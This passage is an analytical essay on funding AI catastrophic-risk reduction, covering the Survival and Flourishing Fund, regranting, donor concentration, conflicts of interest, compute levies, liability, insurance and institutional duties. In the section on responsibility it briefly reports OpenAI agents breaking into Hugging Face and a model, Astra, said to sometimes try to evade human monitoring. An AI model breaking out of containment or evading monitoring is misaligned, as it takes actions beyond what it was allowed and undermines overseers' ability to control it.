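The fund had divided its evaluators into three tracks, and the estimates for these were even less accurate. The Freedom Track, which the organisers had expected to distribute $2–4 million, recommended $31.2 million. It had also far exceeded the same estimate in 2025, with $14 million. The final split depends on how much the funders trust each evaluator, which they decide near the end, so applicants can't learn much from a track's advertised size.

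Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, admitted in September 2026 that the round had gone badly in some respects. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and "delays in grant decisions". The company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

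Part of the confusion was about the fund's advisory panel. The company had told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, when it could only advise. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The company itself can refuse to handle a grant, so an evaluator's enthusiasm isn't always enough for the grant to go ahead.

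*SFF is very suboptimal* has a longer list of complaints. The organisers had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. Some evaluators drew curves that didn't match their views. One initially assigned zero value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, then changed some curves after a colleague objected. An error like this can deprive a large group of funding even though nobody decided it should get less.

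In a reply under *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund's organisers said that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that faster "speculation grants" had paid out over $8 million in April and May. Despite its title, the post estimates that the fund's grants probably achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

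Regranting means giving a budget to someone else, often an individual, who makes grants at their own discretion. It is fast because only one person has to approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants work this way, as do regrantors' grants through Manifund.

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process with a shorter application. Habryka, who helped develop the original, runs the platform. Funders can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or bring their own advisers. Neither evaluators nor other funders can veto a grant, so it has less protection against one person's mistaken enthusiasm.

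| Method | Who decides | Time to a decision | Money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Two funders, advised by 12 evaluators | Five months | $63.1m recommended |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Several funders, advised by 15 evaluators | Two months planned | About $45m expected |
| Speculation grants | About 40 people with separate budgets | Faster than the main round | About $20m in budgets |
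| Manifund | Individual regrantors and donors | Days | $7.1m donated by 1 November |

Lightcone Commons hopes to run a round every month. It had published no results by 1 November, a week after its target date, so its speed is still mostly unproven.

The two approaches can work together. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give trusted people, called regrantors, a budget for immediate grants. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. The project gets its money early, and the grant permanently reduces the regrantor's budget only if nobody else agrees with the choice. A regrantor who only predicts other people's choices speeds up funding but adds no new ideas, so a careful funder would still want to support some projects that the wider group rejects.

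Individual regrantors can influence who is considered for funding beyond their own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in its next round only to applicants who have received a speculation grant, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had one. The evaluators may never see an application that interests none of the 40 speculators.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them and keeps 3% itself. If the first round distributes $45 million on evaluators' advice, the 15 evaluators will share about $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. This can attract good people, but evaluators earn nothing for telling a funder to keep the money for a better year. A flat fee would avoid that problem, though it would give evaluators less reason to compete for funders' trust.

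### Dependence on a few donors

Most AI safety funding comes from very few of the field's many funders. Manifund lists 13 main funders with expected giving of about $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient accounts for 54% of it. Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. The result here is about 3, so funding is about as concentrated as if three funders gave equal amounts.

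If Coefficient cut its AI giving by a fifth, the field would lose $200 million, as much as Longview planned to direct that year. A group that loses Moskovitz's confidence may also lose several of its funders at once.

Regranting gives more people a say in who gets funded, but much of the money still comes from the same donors. BlueDot, for example, chooses its own grantees, but Coefficient provided over a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, and also gave it a grant to take over one of Coefficient's own programmes. Applicants rejected by one can get a second opinion from the other, but a fall in the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, would affect both.

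A group can protect itself by finding several funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), this mix helps it stay independent and survive changes in funding. Resolution has only one funder for now, Coefficient, and plans to find others once it has shown results.

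Having one funder has advantages. Resolution's leaders applied to one grantmaker and had an answer in six weeks, with no funders waiting to see what others would give. A group with five funders may have to write five applications and five sets of reports. Speed may matter more to a new organisation at first, but the risk of relying on one funder grows as the organisation hires people whose jobs depend on that funder's decision.

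### Money from AI companies

The expected influx of new donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and more dependent on AI companies. The Next Web points out that much of the new money will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many of the grantees examine. The OpenAI Foundation's tie is especially close, since it both owns shares in OpenAI and controls the company.

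Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives $5 million a year to a group that tests its models. If the group publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $10 million, twice the annual grant. The group's director can work this out before publishing, even if the donor never mentions it. An incident that makes outside scrutiny most necessary could also reduce the donor's wealth, and with it the funding for that scrutiny.

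Companies also fund outside research directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies contributed the AI Safety Fund's $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the forum, an industry body founded by the four companies, took over. The companies' money pays for research that might not otherwise happen, but an independent manager is an important safeguard when the research is about the companies themselves.

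The Astralis Foundation takes a stricter approach and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. This rule makes its policy grants harder to dismiss as industry lobbying, but it also excludes some of the richest potential donors in the field. If every funder adopted it, the field would lose a lot of funding.

### Conflicts of interest among grantmakers

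People who know enough to judge AI safety projects often work for groups that want the money. At least three of the four publicly named members of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel belong to organisations for which the fund recommended grants in 2025: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company that runs the panel chose members active in the fields they would judge, which makes their opinions more informed but may lead them to judge rivals. It shares the totals of the panel's answers with evaluators but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders, so applicants can't tell whether a competitor opposed them.

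An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Main Track evaluator in 2025, when the fund recommended $1.6 million for his institute. The Main Track recommended $46,000 of that, and nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track, where he didn't serve. Publishing the breakdown by track lets outsiders check for favouritism, which they couldn't do from the totals alone.

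Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee, which could conflict with deciding whether to fund it. Staff can sometimes attend board meetings as observers instead.

Investments can also give funders a conflict of interest. Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes buy shares in AI security or biosecurity companies whose work they want to support. Coefficient also funds groups that work on AI laws, and a law requiring better protection for model weights would raise the value of a company that sells it. In October 2026, Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would donate their entire stakes in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The charity reports that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027,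 though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

Giving away the shares removes the direct financial motive, but the motive could return if the shares crowd out Good Ventures' cash grants to the same charity. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million from Good Ventures for the charity's bed nets, separately from the donated shares. If the shares later bring the charity $100 million and Good Ventures therefore gives it $100 million less, Good Ventures is as well off as if it had kept the shares. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this. To rule it out, Coefficient could promise to set its malaria grants without regard to the shares, or spread the shares among charities it doesn't otherwise fund.

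The policy also means less money for catastrophic risk reduction. A funder that kept its shares could sell the successful ones and spend the proceeds on more AI safety work. Coefficient's AI programmes get no money back, so each investment has to be worth making as a grant.

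## Whether developers, taxpayers or donors should pay

Donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn pay for much of the independent work on AI safety, although they don't run the companies that create the risk. Those companies and the public would benefit from the work, but neither has much incentive to pay for it voluntarily.

### Why nobody pays enough

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on other people without compensating them, and that its price doesn't include. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI. Developers keep the profits from more powerful models, while the risk falls on everyone, including future generations.

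Reducing catastrophic risk is a public good, because people benefit whether or not they pay and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose a $100 million research project would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the project is worth $10 to each American and $3.3 billion to the country. No individual will pay $100 million for a benefit of $10. A developer worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the catastrophe gains only about $1 million, so it won't fund the project either.

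The US government should fund the project, but governments have a version of the same problem. If the project cost $4 billion, a government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would reject it, even though the other 7.7 billion people would benefit too.

Companies have commercial reasons to prevent accidents that would drive customers away. These reasons are weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Jones concludes that some intervention could almost certainly make people better off without making anyone worse off. Estimates of the right total spending start at about 0.1% of US GDP a year, and voluntary contributions are unlikely to raise that much.

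### Three principles from climate ethics

Philosophers have long debated who should pay for climate change. Three of their principles also apply to catastrophic risk:

- Contributor pays (also called "polluter pays"): those who cause the risk should pay in proportion to how much of it they cause.
- Beneficiary pays: those who gain from the risky activity should pay, even if someone else carries it out.
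- Ability to pay: those who can best afford it should pay, whoever caused the risk.

| | Did they cause the risk? | Do they gain from the activity? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | AI risk and part of the risk from engineered pandemics | Yes | Some hold over $100 billion in cash |
| Chip makers | Indirectly, by supplying developers | Yes, whichever developer succeeds | The largest can |
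| States | Nuclear risk, and AI risk where they promote or fail to regulate it | Yes, through taxes and military uses | Rich ones can |
| Donors | Usually not | Those who own AI shares do | The richest can |

The contributor principle is simpler to apply to AI than to the climate in one respect, because AI developers know about the danger, while much of the warming so far comes from people who didn't know that their emissions did harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman as expecting "serious, or potentially serious, short-term issues" in cybersecurity and biology. But an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, and after the worst kind there would be nobody left to compensate. Developers would therefore have to pay for creating the risk, whether or not it ever led to harm.

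The principles conflict most over risks that AI developers didn't create. States built the nuclear arsenals, so under the contributor principle those states should pay to make the arsenals safer. North Korea would owe a share it could hardly afford, and Germany, which has no nuclear weapons of its own, would owe little. Under ability to pay, Germany would owe far more than North Korea. Nobody creates natural pandemics, so the contributor principle doesn't determine who should pay for protection against them, while ability to pay favours funding it from general taxes.

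Many programmes reduce several risks with different causes. Suppose AI doubles the chance of an engineered pandemic from 2% to 4%, and there is a further 1% chance of an equally bad natural one. Developers have then added two of the five percentage points of total risk. If air filters and early detection cost $1 billion and work equally well against all these pandemics, developers should pay $400 million under the contributor principle. Terrorists who might cause the rest of the engineered risk won't pay, and nobody caused the natural risk, so taxpayers would pay the remaining $600 million.

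It seems best to charge contributors to a risk for what they add, and to divide the remaining cost by ability to pay. Charging contributors is fair and, unlike the other two principles, gives them a reason to add less risk. Donors who neither caused a risk nor profited from it owe no more than other equally rich people, so the few who now fund most of the field are partly paying other people's share. The OpenAI Foundation is different because nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI.

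### A levy on chips or compute

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax can have two aims, which require very different rates.

The first aim of a levy is to raise money, and a low rate is enough. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. A levy of just over 2% on the two companies' compute spending would raise $1.7 billion, as much as all the philanthropic budgets for the year combined.

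The other aim is to discourage the risk by making developers pay its full external cost. Suppose a decade of AI development creates a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected cost to Americans alone, at $10 million per life, is $33 trillion, or $3.3 trillion a year. This is more than 40 times what the two companies spend on compute, so a levy that large would amount to a ban. If the chance were 0.01%, the levy would be about 42% of their compute spending. Nobody knows the risk well enough to set a levy that matches its cost, but a government can still choose a rate that raises a useful amount.

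Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in taxes, which firms already know how to file and governments know how to audit. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. There are precedents too. Tobacco companies pay fees that help fund the US agency regulating them, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

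A levy on compute also has drawbacks. It charges the same for a chip that runs safety experiments as for one that trains a dangerous model. A discount for safety work would fix that but reward companies for relabelling other research as safety work. Developers may move their computing abroad. The revenue may go to unrelated programmes unless the law reserves it for safety.

The company that pays a levy may not bear its cost. If chip makers can't quickly produce more chips and buyers already pay as much as they are willing to, a tax on chips comes mostly out of the chip makers' profits. If supply can grow, developers and their customers bear more of the tax. A government could therefore collect the levy from whichever company is easiest to audit, provided it doesn't charge the chip maker, the data centre and the developer for the same risk.

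### Liability when developers misjudge the risk

Liability makes developers pay after harm has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues model when this works. Suppose a developer can sell an AI system to a population of N people. Each extra user gains u and causes an expected harm h to every person in the population. The developer suffers a fraction χ of the harm that an ordinary person does. It can charge users everything the system is worth to them, so without regulation it sells if

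u ≥ χ × h

Selling is good for society only if

u ≥ (N + χ) × h

With 330 million people and a gain of $330 per user, society should reject the system if h exceeds a ten-thousandth of a cent, but a developer that suffers as much as anyone else (χ = 1) will sell it unless h exceeds $330.

If the developer has to compensate everyone for the harm that occurs, its condition for selling a system matches society's only if both expect the same amount of harm. If the developer expects a tenth as much harm as society does, it will sell systems that society expects to do up to ten times as much harm as good.

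The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate. This can stop a harmful system from being sold to everyone, because the regulator can tax away all the revenue. It works less well for trials, in which a developer sells to a limited number of people to find out how dangerous a system is. Developers who expect good results want larger trials, so they should face a higher tax. But the regulator can't observe what developers expect, and they would all claim to be pessimists to pay less. A single rate makes some trials too large and others too small.

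Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule solves this problem. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a trial and caps the number of users, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. In their model, this rule gives the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

The result depends on a trial revealing the danger and on withdrawal ending it. Withdrawal does little if someone has already stolen the AI's weights. If a release can't be reversed at all, the best rule in the model is to allow or forbid it according to the regulator's estimate, which may be wrong. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), instead found that testing or approval alone was not enough and that mandatory testing worked best when combined with liability. Testing is part of the solution in both versions, so it is the more dependable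 recommendation.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Covid cost the United States. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a limit on what a company can pay strengthens the case for measures that apply in advance, such as mandatory insurance.

Insurance replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. Suppose a law requires $10 billion of cover and an insurer sees a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay it all. The premium will be at least $50 million a year, and a developer that convinces the insurer it has halved the risk will save $25 million of that. But the insurer would never have to pay more than $10 billion, so the premium hardly depends on whether a disaster would kill thousands of people or billions.

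Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. A government could then offer the insurance itself, but taxpayers would pay if it set the premium too low.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a reason to accept inspections that no law requires. However, if a customer misuses a certified model, the victims or taxpayers may have to bear the cost.

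### Combining the instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | Effect on developers' choices | Money for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on chips or compute | Chip makers, developers and customers | Small at a low rate | Yes, if the law reserves it |
| Liability | Developers, after harm | Strong for harms they expect and can afford | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, in advance | Depends on how well premiums track risk | No |
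| Required safety spending | Developers | Changes how they divide their budgets | Only if the rule counts outside grants |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Little direct effect | Yes |
| Trials and approval | Developers, plus whoever funds the regulator | Strong | No |

Combining trials and approval with a small levy would both control what developers do and pay for independent research, which no single instrument does. The levy could also pay for the regulator. Liability would still be useful for harms small enough for a company to pay for. Required spending suits work that only a developer can do, such as experiments on its unreleased models.

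### What governments fund now

Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced AI, according to Faivre and Cen. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received at least $55 million in total for AI research and has requested $73 million for 2027, including money to expand CAISI. Anthropic spent $10 million on compute about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. A levy of 13 cents per $1,000 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending would cover CAISI's 2026 budget.

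The US government is spending far more on using AI than on CAISI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, although the pledge may cover several years.

A newer programme, AI Forge, will pay universities to study how to understand AI systems' decisions, keep the systems under control and make them withstand attacks. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced it in June 2026. They worked with companies and more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies on a list of 15 research challenges, which they plan to revise every six months. They received nearly 130 responses when they asked universities what they could contribute, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

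NSF justifies AI Forge by pointing out that companies neglect such problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. But the programme also aims to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, so it isn't purely a safety programme. Its official pages give no budget. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's blog, puts projects at $750,000 to $3 million each, but neither agency has confirmed this. If that is right, 20 projects would cost between $15 million and $60 million.

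Britain started earlier, in 2023, when its government gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute. Taxpayers provide only part of the money for the institute's Alignment Project, and Manifund lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and OpenAI among the backers. No breakdown by funder has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether developers, taxpayers or donors pay for most of it.

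Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The European Union relies more on regulation. Its AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision before full release, much as in the two-stage rule.

### Work that only governments can do

Donors spend far more on AI safety than CAISI does, but they can't take over its role if the government withdraws. A nonprofit can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, whereas a government can make testing compulsory and block the release of a model that fails. A government can also let its testers use classified information, which they may need to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

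Only governments can collect a levy, enforce liability, agree to treaties or change how their own nuclear forces operate. They can also order quarantines and buy vaccines for a whole population. Donors can pay researchers to design these measures, but the measures have no effect until a government adopts them.

Some other work doesn't need legal powers but is unlikely to happen without public money. Faivre and Cen's examples are common standards, shared testing tools and systems for reporting incidents, which no single company will fully fund. Donors could pay for these, but companies may be more willing to report embarrassing failures if the law requires their competitors to do the same, so public authority would also help with incident reporting.

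### Whether donors subsidise the companies

Critics could object that philanthropy for AI safety subsidises rich companies, such as Anthropic, that should pay for it themselves. A developer that gets a safety method from a nonprofit doesn't have to invent one, and can spend the savings on building more powerful models.

This objection is stronger when the developer would have paid for more of the work itself. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a monitoring tool, and the developer would otherwise have paid for 40% of the work. The grant then adds $6 million of safety work and saves the developer $4 million. If each dollar saved goes to capability research and does half as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the grant is worth $4 million of safety work. Under the same assumption, the grant does more harm than good if the developer would have paid for more than two-thirds of the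 work.

Saving a wealthy developer money may do little harm, because another $4 million won't get it many more chips or researchers. Saving staff time is more valuable to the developer. If a nonprofit's engineers fix a problem for free, the developer's own engineers can go back to building the next model.

The main reply to the objection is that the risk remains while donors wait for companies to pay. Suppose donors withhold $10 million for two years in the hope that developers will then contribute $10 million they would otherwise never give. If the field's funding doubles in that time, as in the earlier example of a two-year delay, the donors' money will do as much good as $4.8 million today, and the developers' money as much as $4 million. The total, $8.8 million, is less than the original $10 million, so withholding the money would be a mistake even if it were certain to work. If the field's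 funding stayed the same, however, waiting would reduce the good done by so little that a 4% chance of success would justify it.

There is little reason to expect waiting to work. Developers neglect the risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. A law could change that, but a donor's decision to stop giving would not.

Taxpayers can also subsidise companies. DARPA promotes AI Forge to developers as a way to use the best university researchers in the US on problems that companies have in common. The public therefore pays for work that may later make commercial models more valuable, and a levy on developers would recover some of that money.

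Donors can limit how much they subsidize AI developers by choosing what they fund. They should be reluctant to pay for work that a company needs before it can sell its next model. They have better reasons to fund independent tests that might delay a release, and research that no current product needs.

Donors can also pay for efforts to make developers and governments contribute more. If $2 million of advocacy made Congress five percentage points more likely to spend another $50 million a year on AI testing for five years, it would add $12.5 million in expected public spending. The advocacy would be worth funding even if a public dollar did only a sixth as much good as a donor's, provided the new spending didn't come out of other safety programmes.

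## How the duties of institutions differ from those of individuals

Where no law settles who pays for reducing catastrophic risk, each developer, foundation and donor has to work out what it owes. Institutions may owe something different from what a person in the same position would, because a company can't feel guilty and a foundation has no family to support.

### Whether an institution can have duties

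Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs and goals, and pursues its goals in the light of its beliefs. A company with working decision procedures can do this, and its beliefs need not match those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to delay a model. They agree that they should delay only if the model is dangerous and a delay would make it safer.

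| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay make it safer? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the board accepts each of the two reasons for a delay, but a majority also rejects the delay. To avoid contradicting itself, the board needs a rule that sometimes overrides the majority. For example, it could vote only on the two reasons and delay the model if both pass. The company would then delay the model even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't, so the decision would be attributable to the company in a way that it isn't to most of its directors.

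List and Pettit consider a group responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can understand and judge the options, and the group controls which one it takes. A large AI developer meets all three conditions when it decides whether to release a model.

One objection to the idea that companies have duties of their own is that a company acts only through people. If the manager who approves a release controls the outcome, the company seems to have no control of its own, and its duties are really hers. List and Pettit reply with an example from physics. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature of the water ensures that some molecule will. In the same way, a company's rules and incentives can ensure that somebody approves the release, whoever the manager is.

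Blaming only individuals can leave nobody accountable for a disaster. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, 193 people died. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody.

This reply is enough for dividing budgets because it explains why an institution's obligations outlast the people who took them on, though it doesn't show that companies are moral agents in every sense that people are. OpenAI still owed the compute it pledged in 2023 after both leaders of its Superalignment team had left. A sceptic could say instead that whoever runs OpenAI owes the compute while they hold the post, and would reach nearly the same conclusions.

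### Which duties bind whom

A perfect duty, such as the duty to repay a loan, requires or forbids a specific act. An imperfect duty lets its holder choose how, when and toward whom to fulfil it. Duties to help people in need are usually imperfect, since nobody can help everyone.

Duties can also be divided into duties not to endanger people and duties to aid them. The first are mostly perfect and the second mostly imperfect, but a promise or a job can make a duty to aid perfect. For example, a lifeguard can't excuse letting one swimmer drown by planning to save another next week.

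| | Duty not to endanger | Duty to aid |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Perfect, and the main duty it has | Imperfect, apart from promises |
| State | Perfect for its own weapons and programmes | Owed to its own residents, with latitude over the means; imperfect toward foreigners |
| Foundation | Perfect, but it mostly arises when a grant could backfire | Imperfect, within its charter and its promises |
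| Private donor | Perfect, but it seldom arises | Imperfect |

A developer's duty not to endanger people has to mean keeping the risk below some limit and taking any further precaution whose burden is small relative to the safety it adds. It can't mean imposing no risk at all, since that standard would forbid anyone from driving a car. The limit would have to be very low, because even a 0.01% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 deaths on average.

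A perfect duty changes how the rule of equal marginal value applies. Suppose a developer has $100 million for reducing risk and needs to spend $60 million on safety work to keep its next model below the limit. Each additional $1 million would do twice as much good in pandemic preparedness as in that safety work. A donor with the same $100 million should fund only pandemic work until the marginal values are equal. The developer must first spend the $60 million on its own model, and can apply the rule only to the other $40 million.

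A developer might skip safety work on a model and try to make up for it by reducing another risk. Suppose the model adds 0.01 percentage points to everyone's risk of death and the developer's pandemic grants remove 0.02. The same people face both risks, so everyone ends up safer, and the usual objection to such offsets, that they harm one person to help another, mostly doesn't apply. A better objection is that the developer could make the grants without releasing the unsafe model. The offset justifies the release only if the grants depend on it, for instance because the model's profits pay for them. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the developer's own estimates of both numbers.

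### Responsibility for the risk

Institutions differ from ordinary donors in five ways. The most important is having created the danger, because an institution that did so owes the help that a donor would give out of generosity.

In September 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that US water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks will get this help first. The company announced the offer on the day it unveiled Astra, a model it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring.

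A donor who gave $1 billion to protect water utilities would deserve praise, but OpenAI's offer is harder to judge because its own models are among the reasons the utilities need better defences. Part of the offer may therefore only repay what the company owes. The offer may also cost OpenAI far less than $1 billion. If the company earned as much per dollar of computing as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, access with a list price of $1 billion would use about $150 million of compute, although the true cost would be higher if paying customers wanted the same chips. OpenAI also had a duty to keep the agents contained, which the break-in violated, and it can fulfil that duty only through better containment, not through the offer.

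However, the labels in the table don't always capture an institution's responsibilities. If Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI did speed up a leading developer, the funder has some of the obligations of a contributor to the risk, as well as a donor's discretion.

### Mandates and charters

A private donor can switch from funding malaria work to funding AI safety overnight, but a government agency can spend only what the legislature has approved, for the purposes it has named, and a foundation has to stay within the charitable purposes in its charter.

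US law also generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year or face a tax, according to *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian news report that draws on *Fortune*. The Musk Foundation had about $16 billion at the end of 2025 and gave almost $400 million that year, or 2.5%. It can make up a shortfall the following year, so the low figure doesn't prove a violation. More than three-quarters of the money went to another nonprofit that Elon Musk founded, which runs schools near Austin. A payout rule can therefore make a foundation spend faster without much affecting whom it helps.

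A mandate can excuse an institution for not aiding people outside its purpose, but not for endangering people. The director of a cancer charity does nothing wrong by refusing to fund a shelter against nuclear war, even if the shelter would save more lives, because donors gave the money to fight cancer. A mandate is also a weak excuse if the institution wrote it and could amend it, as a company can with its own safety policy.

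### Justifying decisions to the public

Taxpayers can't take their money elsewhere, so a state owes them reasons they could accept without sharing its officials' philosophy. A person who gives away her own salary owes strangers much less of an explanation. The state's duty to give such reasons is one reason for limits on how far it may act on longtermist values.

Foundations and large donors fall between individuals and governments because taxpayers help pay for their gifts. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents in tax for each dollar she gives, the public pays $35 million of a $100 million gift. That supports asking for a list of grants and a short reason for each, but it doesn't entitle the public to choose the charity.

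The OpenAI Foundation disclosed less than this about its AI safety work. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but Manifund found that it hadn't published a list of them by 1 November. Some secrecy is defensible, since naming a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens could help someone steal them. But that risk doesn't apply to most grants for testing AI models, and a foundation can publish totals by type of work without naming anyone.

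### Power over what others do

A state can require every developer to meet a safety standard. A leading developer can help pass or block such a law, and a large foundation can decide which research fields exist. Most individuals can do none of these things, so they can judge a donation by its direct results.

A powerful institution may reduce risk more by influencing others than by changing its own conduct. Suppose one developer accounts for a fifth of the total risk from AI. Halving its own share would cut the total by 10%. Using the same staff and money to support a law with a one-in-four chance of halving everyone's share would cut the total by 12.5% on average. A donor choosing between these options should support the law. The developer should support it too, but not by neglecting its own models, because its responsibility for them is a perfect duty.

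Powerful institutions can also do harm by staying silent. Lawmakers may take a leading developer's silence about a bill as a sign that the bill is unworkable, whereas an individual's silence has no effect.

### Scale and donor lotteries

Large funders lower the value of their own later dollars. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for AI safety in 2026 adds about 17% to what other philanthropic funders in the field planned to give. If returns are logarithmic, the Foundation's last dollar does about 15% less good than its first. A $5,000 gift lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 0.0003%. A small donor who wants to do the most good can therefore ignore diminishing returns and give everything to whichever option looks best.

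Finding the best option takes the same amount of time whether one gives $5,000 or $500,000. A donor lottery solves this problem by pooling many small gifts and letting one randomly chosen donor decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning equals her share of the pool. Carl Shulman explained the idea in *Donor lotteries: demonstration and FAQ* (2016).

Suppose 100 donors pool $5,000 each and hold a lottery to decide who directs the $500,000. Each has a 1% chance of winning, so on average each still directs $5,000. If 100 hours of research would make a donor's giving 20% better, then for a donor giving $5,000 alone, those hours add as much good as another $1,000. That is about $10 an hour, which is probably not worth her time. For the lottery winner, the same hours add as much good as another $100,000, and the other 99 donors do no research.

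In 2017, Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, won the right to direct $100,000 in one of the first donor lotteries. He gave most of it to ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter.

Some donors will dislike a lottery that gives them a 99% chance of deciding nothing, because they are averse to making no difference rather than to bad outcomes. Others may worry that the winner will fund something they oppose, but donors who support it would have given it their own money anyway, and the lottery doesn't change how much each side directs on average. A finance ministry has no use for a lottery, since it already has enough money to justify the research and would struggle to explain the draw to voters.

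### Whether others' neglect reduces what one owes

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer holds that the duty is the same however far away the child is, and even if other people could help just as easily. A rich person who follows this principle has to keep giving until another dollar would harm her about as much as it would help others.

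Liam Murphy thinks it is unfair to require people who do their part to make up for those who don't. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he treats beneficence as a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than would be required if everyone did their share.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of risk reduction would cost about $40 billion a year, or about $120 for each American if divided equally. If half of Americans refuse to pay, Murphy holds that the rest should pay no more than $120 each, while under Singer's principle, they should pay at least $240 each if they can afford it.

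Dividing the cost in proportion to wealth makes the gap between Murphy's and Singer's views much wider for the richest donors. American households own very roughly $170 trillion, so $40 billion a year is about 0.024% of their wealth. At that rate, a donor with $10 billion would owe $2.4 million a year. Even at a rate 50 times as high, she would owe only about $120 million. If she gives $500 million a year to reduce catastrophic risk, she has gone far beyond her share on Murphy's view, but Singer would still tell her to continue.

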